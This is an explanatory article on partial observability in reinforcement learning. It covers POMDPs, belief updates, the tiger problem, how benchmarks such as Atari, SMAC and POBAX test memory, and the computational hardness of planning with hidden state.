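# Partial observability: how hidden state separates game-playing agents from real-world control

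## What it means for an agent not to see the state

In artificial intelligence, an agent acts under partial observability when what it currently perceives is not enough to determine the state of the world. A poker player cannot see the other players' cards, a robot in an office building may not be able to tell similar corridor junctions apart, and a driver approaching a blind corner cannot see what is around it. The idea belongs to the mathematical theory of sequential choice, which deals with agents whose earlier choices affect the situations they meet later. The problem of hidden state is easiest to explain by starting with the theory's simpler case, in which the agent sees everything that matters.

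### Agents, states and rewards

Russell and Norvig's textbook chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators such as motors or a screen. This covers people, robots, chess programs and even pocket calculators, though Russell and Norvig concede that viewing a calculator as an agent does little to explain it.

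The *state* is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next, given what the agent does. The agent takes an *action* and then receives a *reward*, a single number by which the designer expresses the goal. A chess program might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between, while a robot learning to leave a maze might lose a point for every step it spends inside. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks its actions. In *reinforcement learning*, the agent tries actions and shifts its policy towards those that brought more reward, without being shown the right action. This is hard because the reward for a good move may arrive forty moves later.

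A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, is a tuple (S, A, T, R). S is the set of states and A is the set of actions. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking that action. The agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually discounted so that a reward t steps away is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) points out that this discounted sum equals the total reward the agent would expect, without discounting, if the process had a 1 − γ chance of stopping after every step.

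What makes the process "Markov" is that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. Once the agent knows the present state, learning about earlier ones would not change any of the probabilities. This is the *Markov property*, and it is really a condition on what counts as the state. Take chess. Someone who sits down at a half-finished game can play on about as well as someone who has watched from the first move, but not quite from a photograph of the board. Whether a king may still castle depends on whether it has already moved, and the photograph does not show that. The remedy is to make castling rights part of the state, along with whose turn it is and the few other facts on which the rules depend. (An MDP has only one decision-maker. The opponent's replies go into T, which works so long as the opponent keeps to one way of playing.)

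An agent that sees the state of an MDP needs no memory. If the process has no fixed end and later rewards are discounted, at least one optimal policy chooses each action using only the current state and stays the same over time. If the process stops after a fixed number of steps, the best action may also depend on how many steps remain, but not on earlier states or actions.

Poker's rules are no more obscure than those of chess, but the state includes cards that the player cannot see. Two deals can give a player the same hand and the same sequence of bets while the opponent holds a pair of aces in one and nothing in the other. The player would like to fold in the first and call in the second, but no policy based only on what the player sees can do this. Poker is also an imperfect-information game, which adds complications because the opponent who holds the hidden cards is reasoning about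 the player too.

### When the agent gets only observations

A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O) that adds two parts to an MDP. Ω is the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a) is the probability that the agent perceives observation o after taking action a and reaching state s′. The states still have the Markov property, and rewards still depend on the true state. An MDP is the special case in which each observation identifies the state.

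The idea came from operations research, where Åström (1965) gave an early treatment in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*. Artificial intelligence researchers later adopted it for planning, in work such as Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman's *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* gave an early example from machine maintenance, in which an operator sees what comes out of a machine and has to infer the condition of the parts inside.

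Missing information does not always matter. A driver, for example, does not need to know the colour of the car behind. Russell and Norvig observe that an environment is effectively fully observable if the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice of action, and that what is relevant depends on the goal.

When the missing information does matter, an agent can still treat its latest observation as if it were the state. The robot in the office building would then do the same thing at every junction that looks the same, which Kaelbling and colleagues call "hardly a promising approach". How badly this works depends on the layout. Baisero, in *Partially Observable Control & Stateful Partially Observable RL (PORL)*, compares two small mazes in which the agent sees only the three-by-three patch of squares around itself. In the first, a policy that reacts only to the current patch always reaches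 the goal, though by a longer route than necessary. In the second, two stretches of corridor look identical but lie on opposite sides of the goal, so the agent should go east in one and west in the other. A policy that always responds to them in the same way fails from one side. Choosing a direction at random at each ambiguous square eventually gets the agent to the goal from both sides, but with a lot of wandering. A deterministic policy with some memory reaches the goal from both sides without random choices.

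An agent can base its decisions on, at most, its *history*, the full sequence of its observations and actions so far, (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, oₜ). The history includes actions because they can change parts of the state that the agent does not see. For example, someone turning the dial of a safe in the dark can't see its position, so they have to remember which way they turned it.

In a POMDP, a policy that maps histories to actions can do everything that any policy can do. Such policies are hard to use in practice because histories grow without limit and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. As Baisero stresses, a learning agent almost never sees the same history twice, so it cannot rely on repeated experience to learn what works after each one.

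### The belief

There is a summary of the history that loses nothing of value. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, given the history: b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s. When the agent takes action a and then perceives o, the new belief b′ follows from the old one:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The term b(s) is the probability the agent assigned to state s before the action. Multiplying it by T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the state was s and the action led to s′, and summing over s gives the total probability of arriving in s′. The agent can make this prediction without observing anything. The factor O(o | s′, a) then weights each candidate state by how probable the actual observation would be there. The results do not generally add up to 1, which is why the formula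 uses ∝ ("proportional to"). Dividing them by their total, which is the overall probability of perceiving o, makes them a probability distribution again.

Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four cells in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The actions EAST and WEST move the agent in the chosen direction nine times in ten and in the opposite direction otherwise. An agent that runs into the end of the row stays where it is. The agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4. It tries EAST and does not see the goal.

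To be in cell 2 now, the agent must have started in cell 1 and moved as intended, which has probability 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. Cell 4 also gets 0.3, from an agent already there that pushed against the wall. Cell 1 gets about 0.07, from failed moves that began in cell 1 or cell 2. The remaining third goes to the goal cell, but O is zero there because the agent would have seen the goal. Rescaling the rest gives (0.10, 0.45, 0, 0.45). After a second EAST, again with no goal in sight, the belief is roughly (0.10, 0.16, 0, 0.74). The agent has seen the same featureless cell twice and is now fairly confident of being at the far end, which it could not have inferred from any single observation.

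An agent keeps a whole distribution over states, not just the most probable state, because a good action often depends on how unsure the agent is. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that may be almost certain it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor. If it acted as if it were on the likelier floor, it could go to the wrong room, when it would do better to read a sign first. Averaging the two possibilities would be worse, since it would put the robot on a floor where it almost certainly is not.

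The belief can replace the history. Lambrechts (2025) states this as two theorems in *Learning to Remember the Past by Learning to Predict the Future*. First, the next belief depends only on the last belief, the action and the new observation, so the agent can update it step by step. Second, the best result the agent can expect from an action is the same whether it is given the full history or only the belief. A POMDP is therefore also an MDP whose states are beliefs, and these states have the Markov property.

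There are infinitely many possible beliefs even when there are only two states, so optimal plans are hard to compute. Updating a belief also requires accurate T and O, and an agent with a wrong model will calculate a precise but false belief. Lambrechts adds that an agent usually does not have the belief, so it must learn some other form of *memory*, meaning whatever it carries forward from its history.

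### The tiger problem

The standard small example of partial observability is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. It gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, losing 1 point each time, and hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time. In the original, opening a door moves the tiger to a random side and play continues. The arithmetic is simpler if the game ends when a door opens, so the figures below are for that version unless otherwise stated.

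The agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each side, so opening either door has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45. If it listens and hears a growl on the left, it weights the left by 0.85 and the right by 0.15, with no other adjustment because listening does not move the tiger. Its belief in "left" becomes 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is much better but still an expected loss. After a second growl on the left, the belief is 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7.

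| Growls heard so far | Belief that the tiger is on the left | Expected value of opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | about 0.97 | about +6.7 |
| right, left | 0.50 | −45 |

(The values exclude points already lost by listening.) Three of these four histories end with the same growl, and an agent that knows only the latest growl has to treat them alike. If it opens a door at all, its best policy is to listen once and then open the door on the quiet side, for an expected total of −7.5 points. An agent with memory can wait until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other. This takes about 2.7 listens on average and gives an expected total of about 4 points. Waiting for a difference of three raises the expected total to a little over 5.

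The agent needs little memory for this. A growl on one side cancels a growl on the other, so the belief depends only on which side has more growls and by how many. The agent can therefore replace a history of any length with a single integer. How large that integer can get depends on how reliably the agent hears. In the original version, where the tiger moves and play continues after a door is opened, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best plan is to open a door once one side leads by two growls. When they lowered the reliability of listening from 85% to 65%, the required lead rose to five.

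Listening is an *information-gathering action*. The agent listens for the information it gains, since the immediate reward is negative. The POMDP has no special category for such actions, which Kaelbling and colleagues consider an advantage because nearly every action both changes the world and reveals something about it. For example, their robot may learn that it is in a dead end by crashing into the wall.

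In the tiger problem, the agent doesn't know the state because its hearing is poor, and it can overcome this by listening repeatedly. In other problems, the agent has to go elsewhere for the information. Baisero describes a maze with a good exit and a bad exit that look the same, and a priest in another part of the maze who knows which is which. An agent that saw the state would walk straight to the good exit, but one that doesn't must first walk away from the exits to reach the priest, then remember the answer and return. This plan is easy to carry out but very hard to learn by trial and error, because every step towards the priest seems wasted.

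### Hidden state and randomness

Hidden state and chance are independent of each other, though both leave an agent unsure of what will happen. Backgammon is full of chance, but both players can see the dice, so Russell and Norvig class it as stochastic and fully observable. An MDP can represent any amount of this kind of uncertainty. The player does not know the next roll but always knows the present position, and needs no memory to play well. In some solitaire card games, nothing random happens after the shuffle, but the player cannot see the face-down cards. In the tiger problem, the tiger stays behind its door for the whole game, and only the agent's hearing is unreliable. Other tasks combine hidden state and chance, such as poker, with its hidden cards and new ones from the deck, and driving, with its hidden traffic and burst tyres.

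Hidden state is easy to confuse with chance because the two can look the same to an agent. If a robot cannot tell two junctions apart, turning left will sometimes lead it to the lift and sometimes to a wall, and it might treat the outcome as random. A better memory would let the robot detect the pattern, but no amount of memory would help it predict the roll of fair dice.

Noise in the agent's actions is a separate problem from hidden state. A robot that overshoots one turn in ten but always knows exactly where it ended up faces an ordinary MDP, and it can see and correct each mistake. Such noise causes more trouble when the state is also hidden. In the row of four cells, if moves were perfectly reliable, the agent would be certain it was in cell 4 after two EASTs without seeing the goal. When moves fail one time in ten, it is only 74% sure, and it can't completely rule out the other two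 non-goal cells until it sees the goal.

Hidden state is also different from ignorance of the rules. A solitaire player may know every rule and still not know the next card. In a new video game, the screen may show the entire state to a player who has no idea what the buttons do. A robot in an unfamiliar building can easily have both problems, and then it must work out where it is using a model of the world that may be wrong.

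Agents have done very well at games and much less well at controlling real machines. One proposed explanation is that hidden state is the main difference between the two. If so, an agent that learns to cope with hidden state in games has learned most of what it would need to control a robot, a vehicle or a balloon.

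## What games hide, and how to tell whether a benchmark tests it

Practice in games can prepare an agent to control a robot or vehicle only if the games hide the kinds of things that real sensors miss, and the agent needs that hidden information to do well. Several popular benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing agents) turned out not to meet the second condition.

### Five kinds of hidden information

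*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) sorts partially observable tasks into eight categories, including noisy readings, blocked views and unknown opponents, and stresses that other forms of partial observability exist. A shorter list is enough for games, where the player may lack information about motion, places out of view, other players' holdings, the identity of objects or the rules.

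A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not where it is going. A robot has the same problem if its joint sensors measure angles but not speeds. Both can estimate the missing motion by comparing readings from slightly different times. This is easy in Pong because every frame shows the ball's exact position. Real sensor readings contain small errors, and if two readings are taken a hundredth of a second apart, converting their difference into a speed multiplies those errors by a hundred.

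In StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies and fight over a map, a player sees only the areas near their own units. In a first-person maze, walls hide almost everything, and the player can see only in the direction they are facing. Both games resemble the driver's blind corner or a robot's search for a cup in another room, and in all of these it helps to remember what was seen earlier. But a StarCraft player always knows exactly where their own units are, while a robot may be unsure of its own position and may mistake a coat for a person. Mazes are closer to the robot's situation because the agent often has to work out where it is, but the walls of most game mazes don't move, unlike the doors and furniture of a real building.

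A poker player has to infer opponents' hidden cards from their behaviour, much as a driver has to infer what other drivers intend to do. In Texas hold'em, a player who has seen only their own two cards knows that an opponent holds one of 1,225 pairs, all equally likely before the betting starts. Drivers rarely bluff, but nobody has a complete list of their possible intentions, let alone the probabilities.

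NetHack, a dungeon exploration game, hides what objects are. A player who finds a ruby potion may not know whether it heals or blinds, because the game shuffles the effects of potions each time it starts. The player can drink it, or take it to a shop, where the price gives a clue to its effect. Household robots face similar problems. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026), a set of simulated household tasks for robots, gives the example of sugar that has dissolved in a cup of water, after which no camera image will show which cup is sweet. Every ruby potion in the same game of NetHack has the same effect, so testing one identifies them all, but testing one cup doesn't show what an identical cup contains.

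Finally, a game may hide its own rules, like the games in ARC-AGI-3, which come without instructions. Unknown rules can be modeled as a part of the hidden state that never changes, so that every observation becomes evidence about them. A robot faces a similar problem when it lifts a box of unknown weight or crosses a floor of unknown slipperiness. But the rules of a game are usually exact and stay the same long enough for a player to learn them, while a robot's conditions change as floors get wet and joints wear out.

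### Weak and strong partial observability

How far back an agent has to remember also matters. Let V(k) be the best expected total reward for a policy that uses only the last k observations and the actions between them, and let V(H) be the best for a policy that uses the whole history. V(k) never falls as k grows, and it never exceeds V(H). Partial observability is *weak* if V(k) comes close to V(H) for some small k, however long the task lasts, and *strong* if the agent needs information from long ago. The boundary is fuzzy because it depends on what counts as close and small.

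Pong is weakly partially observable, since two or three frames are enough to track the ball. The standard small example of the strong kind is the T-Maze, which Tao and colleagues use as a basic check. A sign at the start of a corridor shows whether to turn up or down at the far end, and the agent can't see it again on the way to the junction. In their version, the correct turn earns 4 points and the wrong turn loses 0.1. An agent whose window of past observations is shorter than the corridor has to guess and averages 1.95 points before discounting, while an agent that remembers the sign gets 4.

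The T-Maze agent has to remember only one observation, but for a long time. *RMBench* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, instead grades each task by how many past observations it requires. In one task, the robot moves a block, presses a button and then has to put the block back where it came from, which requires a single earlier observation. The task is easy by that measure, but an agent with a short window can still fail it. *Robocasa-Mem* points out that a task's length doesn't show whether it requires memory either, because a task can have many steps that the agent can each choose from what it currently sees.

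An agent can deal with weak partial observability by taking a window of its last few observations as a single input. This quickly becomes impractical when partial observability is strong. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) notes that the window has to grow with the distance between the useful observation and the decision, until it requires too much computation and storage. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) classify their games by the window length needed. A version of Breakout in which the ball disappears needs a window of fixed length, while Minesweeper needs one as long as the game.

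Much real-world control may be of the weak kind. *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory* (2022) cites results from control theory in which a short window of recent readings is enough to approximate the best policy. These results rely on the system being stable, which means the effects of an old disturbance die away and old readings carry little information about the present.

### Why four frames are enough for Atari

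Games for the Atari 2600 console became a standard test of reinforcement learning after DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, learned to play 49 of them from images of the screen. DQN is a neural network that estimates the future reward that would follow each possible action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The network has no memory, but its input is a stack of the last four frames, which is enough to show which way objects are moving and how fast. The stack also includes objects that the console draws only on some frames.

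Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, could not identify any of the 49 Atari games as partially observable once the agent had four frames. They mention Blackjack, with its hidden cards, as a clear exception among Atari games, but the emulator they used did not support it. It is probably fairer to call the 49 games nearly fully observable. Montezuma's Revenge, for example, shows only one of its many rooms at a time, so an agent without memory has no record of which doors it has opened elsewhere.

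To find out whether memory could replace the stack, Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of DQN with a *recurrent* layer, which carries numbers forward from each step to the next, and gave the new network only one frame at a time. In a second experiment they made the games flicker, blanking each frame with probability one half. A player needs at least two visible frames to judge the ball's motion. A stack of four has fewer than two about 31% of the time, and a stack of ten about 1% of the time. So in flickering Pong they gave DQN ten frames, and also trained the recurrent network on sequences of ten.

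| Game | Normal screen: recurrent | Normal screen: stacked | Flickering: recurrent | Flickering: stacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frostbite | 2,875 | 519 | 414 | 436 |
| Beam Rider | 3,269 | 6,923 | 618 | 1,686 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,048 | 2,363 | 1,739 | 1,824 |
| Pong | – | – | 12.1 | −9.9 |

The recurrent network did about as well as the stack overall. On normal screens it was significantly better at Frostbite and significantly worse at Beam Rider, with no significant difference in the other seven games. On flickering screens it was clearly better at Pong and clearly worse at Beam Rider, and Hausknecht and Stone found no systematic benefit across the ten games they tried. Both networks had access to much the same recent history, so the experiment compared two ways of storing a little of the past and did not test long memory. A recurrent network can also win for reasons other than hidden state,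 as it must have at Frostbite, where four frames already show everything relevant.

The recurrent network's one consistent advantage was in handling flicker it had not been trained on. When Hausknecht and Stone trained both networks on normal screens and tested them on flickering ones, both got much worse, but the recurrent network kept more of its score at every level of flicker. This test is closer to what a robot faces when its camera starts dropping frames after training.

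### StarCraft battles won without looking

StarCraft II hides information by design, whereas flickering Atari is an artificial handicap. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) turned the game's battles into a popular test of teamwork under partial observability. In its 14 scenarios, a separate agent controls each unit, sees only what lies within a fixed distance, and cannot send messages. By 2022, hundreds of papers had cited SMAC, and the best methods won almost every battle.

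In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested how much of this success depended on seeing the battle. They trained agents that received only their own identity number and the current time step, so the agents could learn only what to do at each step. Such a policy is *open-loop*, while one that responds to observations is *closed-loop*. With MAPPO, a leading algorithm, the open-loop agents did as well as closed-loop agents on at least four maps. On others, such as a battle of 27 marines against 30, they did much worse but still won often. Ellis and colleagues then tried a second algorithm, QMIX, on the maps that open-loop MAPPO had not completely solved. Open-loop agents failed with both algorithms on only four maps in total.

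The paper's appendix shows that these agents were not quite blind, because they also received the list of actions that the game currently allowed. An attack appears on that list only when the enemy is within range, so an agent could have learned that an enemy was close without seeing it.

A second test did not have this weakness. A trained QMIX team estimates the total reward it can still expect, and Ellis and colleagues trained another network to reproduce those estimates from how long the battle had lasted, with every feature of the battle blanked out. The new network was off by 5–10% of the average estimate for most of a battle, and by about 15% at worst, so elapsed time was nearly enough to predict the team's estimates.

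Every SMAC battle starts with the same units in much the same places, and chance plays little part afterwards. In a world without chance, an agent that knows the starting state can work out every later state from the actions taken, so its belief always puts probability 1 on the true state. Fog still covers the SMAC map, but it hides little that the agent couldn't work out this way. An agent needs to infer hidden state from its observations only if something varies from one game to the next.

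SMAC's fog of war also hid little. Units can see further than they can shoot, and the two sides start close together. *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization* (2020) had already noted that every living agent in these tasks can see nearly all the others.

The repaired benchmark, SMACv2, chooses the units and starting positions at random for each battle. It also gives each type of unit its true sight and attack ranges, with a minimum attack range for units that fight at close quarters. The open-loop agents failed to learn a good policy on any of the new maps. Ellis and colleagues also repeated the blanking test. Blanking increased the error by at least 12% of the average estimate on the new maps they tested, compared with at most 7% on the old ones.

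Random starts force agents to look, but they do not make agents depend on what their teammates have seen. Ellis and colleagues added a harder version that does. Only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure of seeing it afterwards. Each teammate has a probability p of being able to see that enemy, decided by a single random draw that holds for the rest of the battle. They also stopped telling agents which actions were available. The trained teams came close to solving some of the maps with p = 1, but struggled to win even a modest share of battles with p = 0, and p = 0.5 was hardly easier.

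### Looking is not the same as remembering

If an open-loop agent fails at a task, the task requires observations, but it may not require memory, because an agent that reacts only to its latest observation might still do perfectly well. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) trained networks with and without memory under matched conditions on 37 team tasks from several benchmarks. Memory significantly improved performance on 16 of them. Five of the other tasks hide nothing, so a fairer count is 16 out of 32.

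The tasks included SMAX, a faster imitation of SMAC with maps in both the old and the new style. Memory helped on all nine old maps and all three new ones, so it was somewhat useful in the old battles even if a nearly blind agent could win many of them. Tessera and colleagues also tested whether one agent's information helped predict its teammate's actions, beyond what the teammate's own information could predict. It did on two thirds of the maps in each style, which suggests that the redesign may not have made agents depend more on each other's information.

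Their most surprising result is that memory made no significant difference in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and must rely on clues. One possible reason is that the usual software for the game lists the clues each card has received, so the observation already contains much of what an agent would need to remember. Tessera and colleagues suggest another possible reason: the algorithms did not use their memory well. Comparing agents with and without memory cannot show which explanation is right.

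Tasks that look like robotics can also require little memory. In MaBrax, separate agents control parts of a simulated robot's body to move it forward. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues found in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) that agents with no observations at all made some progress, and that networks without memory did better than networks with it. They suggest that the current positions and speeds of the joints already determine the right force to apply. Memory may also help little when a game restricts the player's view. ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and some of the games have a "memory mode" that shows only the area around the player. In *Exploring the Promise and Limits of Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2023), recurrent networks had a clear advantage in only one ProcGen game, Chaser, and a small one in the memory mode of another.

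### Memory improvability

Tao and colleagues propose that a good benchmark should be *memory-improvable*, meaning that agents given more state information do better on it than agents given less, all else roughly equal. The difference in performance is what an agent could hope to gain by using its history to infer what it cannot see. If there is no difference, a memory method that scores well must be doing so for some other reason.

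The POBAX benchmark illustrates this with three versions of Battleship, in which the player fires at squares on a grid to sink hidden ships. In the least informative version, the agent learns only whether its last shot hit. In the "perfect memory" version, it sees a grid with all its past hits and misses. In the full-state version, it also sees the ships. The grid is 10 × 10 and the four ships fill 14 squares, so an agent that sees the ships needs exactly 14 shots. Firing at random without repeating a square takes about 94 shots on average. An agent that sees only its past hits and misses falls in between, because it can follow up a hit and rule out places where no ship would fit.

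POBAX does not let the agent fire at the same square twice. As in SMAC, the list of permitted actions reveals part of the past, which gives even an agent without memory some help.

Much of the paper concerns the condition "all else roughly equal". A popular way to create partial observability is to hide either the joint positions or the joint speeds of a simulated walking robot. An agent that sees only positions can recover the speeds from a few past readings, while one that sees only speeds has to add them up over time to estimate positions. Tao and colleagues compared a recurrent agent that saw only part of the state with a memoryless agent that saw all of it. They expected the agent with the full state to win, but it lost more often than not, for example on the Ant and Walker robots when the recurrent agent saw only positions. Memory cannot add information to the full state, so the recurrent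 agent must have had some other advantage, most likely a network better suited to learning the task.

Tao and colleagues also found that wider networks did better, with diminishing returns, when they tried layers of 32, 64 and 256 units on a Walker with only speeds visible. Having the agent practise on 256 copies of a maze in parallel instead of 64, with the same total amount of experience, generally improved the results too. The agent made fewer updates but based each on more data. A researcher who gave a new memory method a wider network or more parallel copies than its rivals could easily credit the improvement to memory. Tuning may also explain why memory seemed not to help in Battleship in an earlier benchmark, POPGym. Tao and colleagues attribute such disagreements to differences in settings and testing methods.

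POBAX comes with recommended settings for each task. Under these settings, three memory methods all beat the agent that had only observations but fell short of the agent that had more information. As a claim about the tasks, this result is somewhat circular, because Tao and colleagues chose tasks and settings that would produce a gap. They left out one maze because it was too hard for all three methods. Memory improvability is best understood as a property of a task and a training method together.

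### Comparing three agents

The Battleship example suggests a test for any benchmark, which is to train three agents that are as similar as possible except in what they are given. One gets only the latest observation, one gets a perfect record of the past, and one gets the full state. An agent that uses information optimally never does worse with more of it, so scores should stay level or rise in that order.

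| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All three do equally well | The hidden information does not matter for this task |
| The record beats the latest observation | Memory is worth having |
| The full state beats the record | Some information is unavailable or costly to get, and no memory can make up the difference |
| An agent with less information wins | Something else differs, such as the network or the training settings |

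In the tiger problem, an agent with only the latest growl averages −7.5 points, one with a full record of growls averages about 5.2, and one that can see the tiger averages 10. Memory adds about 12.7 points. No memory can recover the remaining 4.8, because the agent loses about 4.2 by listening and 0.6 through the small risk of opening the wrong door. An agent using the memory method being tested should score between −7.5 and 5.2. If it scores well below 5.2, it has failed to learn to use information that was available.

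The test can mislead if it leaves out the agent that has the record. Suppose a game consists of repeatedly guessing a fresh coin toss hidden under a cup. An agent that sees the coin is always right, and any other agent is right half the time, whatever it remembers. Comparing an agent that sees only the latest observation with one that sees the full state would show a large gap, and the game would count as memory-improvable even though memory cannot help. Tao and colleagues recognise that full-state performance is often unachievable, so their upper limit for Battleship is the average result of a player who fires according to a belief about where the ships are, based on an analysis by DataGenetics. In their mazes, however, the upper limit comes from an agent that sees the whole map, including a goal that moves every time. Even an agent with perfect memory would have to search for that goal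 first, so part of the gap cannot be closed. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by pairing games in which the observations contain enough information, in principle, to recover the full state.

Even a perfect record is hard to learn from if it is a long raw history. The Battleship grid works because somebody designed it to present the past in a convenient form. On a physical machine, the full state is usually missing, since only a simulator can supply it. *Detecting partial observability in decision processes and improving value with memory* (Scott, 2022) describes a method for this situation, which looks for signs that different states appear the same to the agent without needing to know what the states are. Engineers can also log every reading and command, then measure whether a robot with a record of its past does better than one without.

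## Planning when the state is uncertain

*Planning* means computing a good policy from a known model, which in a POMDP consists of the probabilities T and O and the rewards R. A planner does not need trial and error, but it must weigh the reward from each action against the information the action reveals. This trade-off makes planning much harder in a POMDP than in an MDP of the same size.

### Beliefs as states

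When a planner treats beliefs as the states of an MDP, the reward for an action is the average of R(s, a) over the possible states, weighted by the belief. The next belief depends on which observation arrives, so the best value attainable from belief b satisfies

V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the updated belief after action a and observation o. In the tiger problem, for example, listening at even odds leads to a belief of 0.85 in one side or the other, each with probability one half.

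A planner cannot work through infinitely many beliefs one by one, but V has a simple shape when the number of steps is finite. Let b now be the probability that the tiger is on the left, and suppose the agent has only one action left. Opening the right-hand door is worth 110b − 100, opening the left-hand door is worth 10 − 110b, and listening is worth −1. These values form three straight lines when plotted against b, and V is the highest of the three at each b. The agent should open the left-hand door if b is below 0.1 and the right-hand door if b is above 0.9. In between, it should listen, which at this point only serves to avoid the risk of opening a door.

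The same reasoning works for longer plans. A plan is a tree that gives a first action and then, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining steps. If the world starts in state s, a plan has an expected total v(s), so its value from belief b is Σₛ b(s) v(s), which is linear in b. There are finitely many plans, so V is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. That makes it *piecewise linear* (made of flat pieces) and *convex* (curving upwards). Smallwood and Sondik proved this in 1973, in the paper with the machine maintenance example.

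A planner can therefore store V exactly, as a list of plans and their values in each state, but the list can become very long. In the original tiger problem, with three actions and two possible observations, there are 3 one-step plans, 27 two-step plans, 2,187 three-step plans and more than 14 million four-step plans. The planner can discard the plans that are not the best for any belief. Most plans fall into this group, but in larger problems too many usually remain.

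Because V is convex, free information never lowers the expected value for a single agent that plans optimally. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several new ones, whose average, weighted by their probabilities, is the old belief. Convexity implies that the average value of the new beliefs, with the same weights, is at least the value of the old one.

### What one more listen is worth

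The *value of information* is the expected value of the best choice made with the information, minus the expected value of the best choice made without it. If the agent in the tiger problem has to open a door at even odds, its expected score is −45 points. If it can listen first, its expected score from opening a door rises to −6.5, so the growl is worth 38.5 points. Listening deducts 1 point, which leaves a net gain of 37.5.

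A second listen seems to be worth nothing. Suppose the first growl came from the left, so that opening the right-hand door is worth −6.5. The next growl comes from the left with probability 0.745, which raises the value of the right-hand door to about 6.7. Otherwise it comes from the right, the odds are even again, and either door is worth −45. The weighted average is −6.5, the same as without the second listen. The second growl has no value because the right-hand door is at least as good as the left-hand one in both cases, so the agent has no reason to change its choice.

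An agent that looked only one listen ahead would therefore open a door after the first growl, and do no better than an agent without memory. The second listen is valuable because the agent can keep listening if the two growls disagree.

| Lead of one side in growls | Belief in that side | Open a door now | Listen once, then open | Listen, then continue optimally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | −7.5 | 5.2 |
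| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | −7.5 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.6 |

The last two columns include the points deducted for the next listen, but no column includes points already lost. At a lead of three, the agent should stop listening. It already expects 9.4 points and can never get more than 10, so another listen would lose more points than it could gain.

The value of information also depends on what other information the agent could get. Being told where the tiger is would be worth 55 points if the agent had to open a door immediately, but only 4.8 if it could listen any number of times first.

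### How hard planning can get

Optimal planning with hidden state is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which is as hard as any problem in the class NP. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause. Any such formula can be turned into a POMDP in which the environment picks one clause at random and hides it. The agent then sets the variables one at a time, and gets 1 point at the end if its choices satisfy the hidden clause. If the agent could see the clause, it would only have to set one variable correctly. Since it can't, it is certain of the point only if its assignment satisfies all the clauses. An optimal planner for this POMDP would therefore solve 3-SAT.

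Observations can make planning harder still, because the plan needs a response to each one. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-complete*, provided the horizon is no longer than the number of states. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long it takes. If P and PSPACE are different, as nearly all researchers believe, no polynomial-time planner exists for this problem. Planning in an MDP, by contrast, takes polynomial time.

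Accepting a plan that is less than optimal does not make planning much easier in the worst case. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) reviews later work showing that getting within a constant distance of the optimal value is also PSPACE-hard. Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, and even that policy may be arbitrarily worse than the best policy with memory.

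If the process has no fixed end, the problem is *undecidable*. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999, without relying on any unproven assumption, that no algorithm can always determine whether some policy achieves at least a given expected reward. This rules out a general method for answering that question exactly, but a planner that discounts future rewards can still get as close to the optimum as required by ignoring everything beyond some distant step. With a discount of 0.95, for example, a reward 90 steps away counts for only about 1% of its full value.

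### When observations reveal enough

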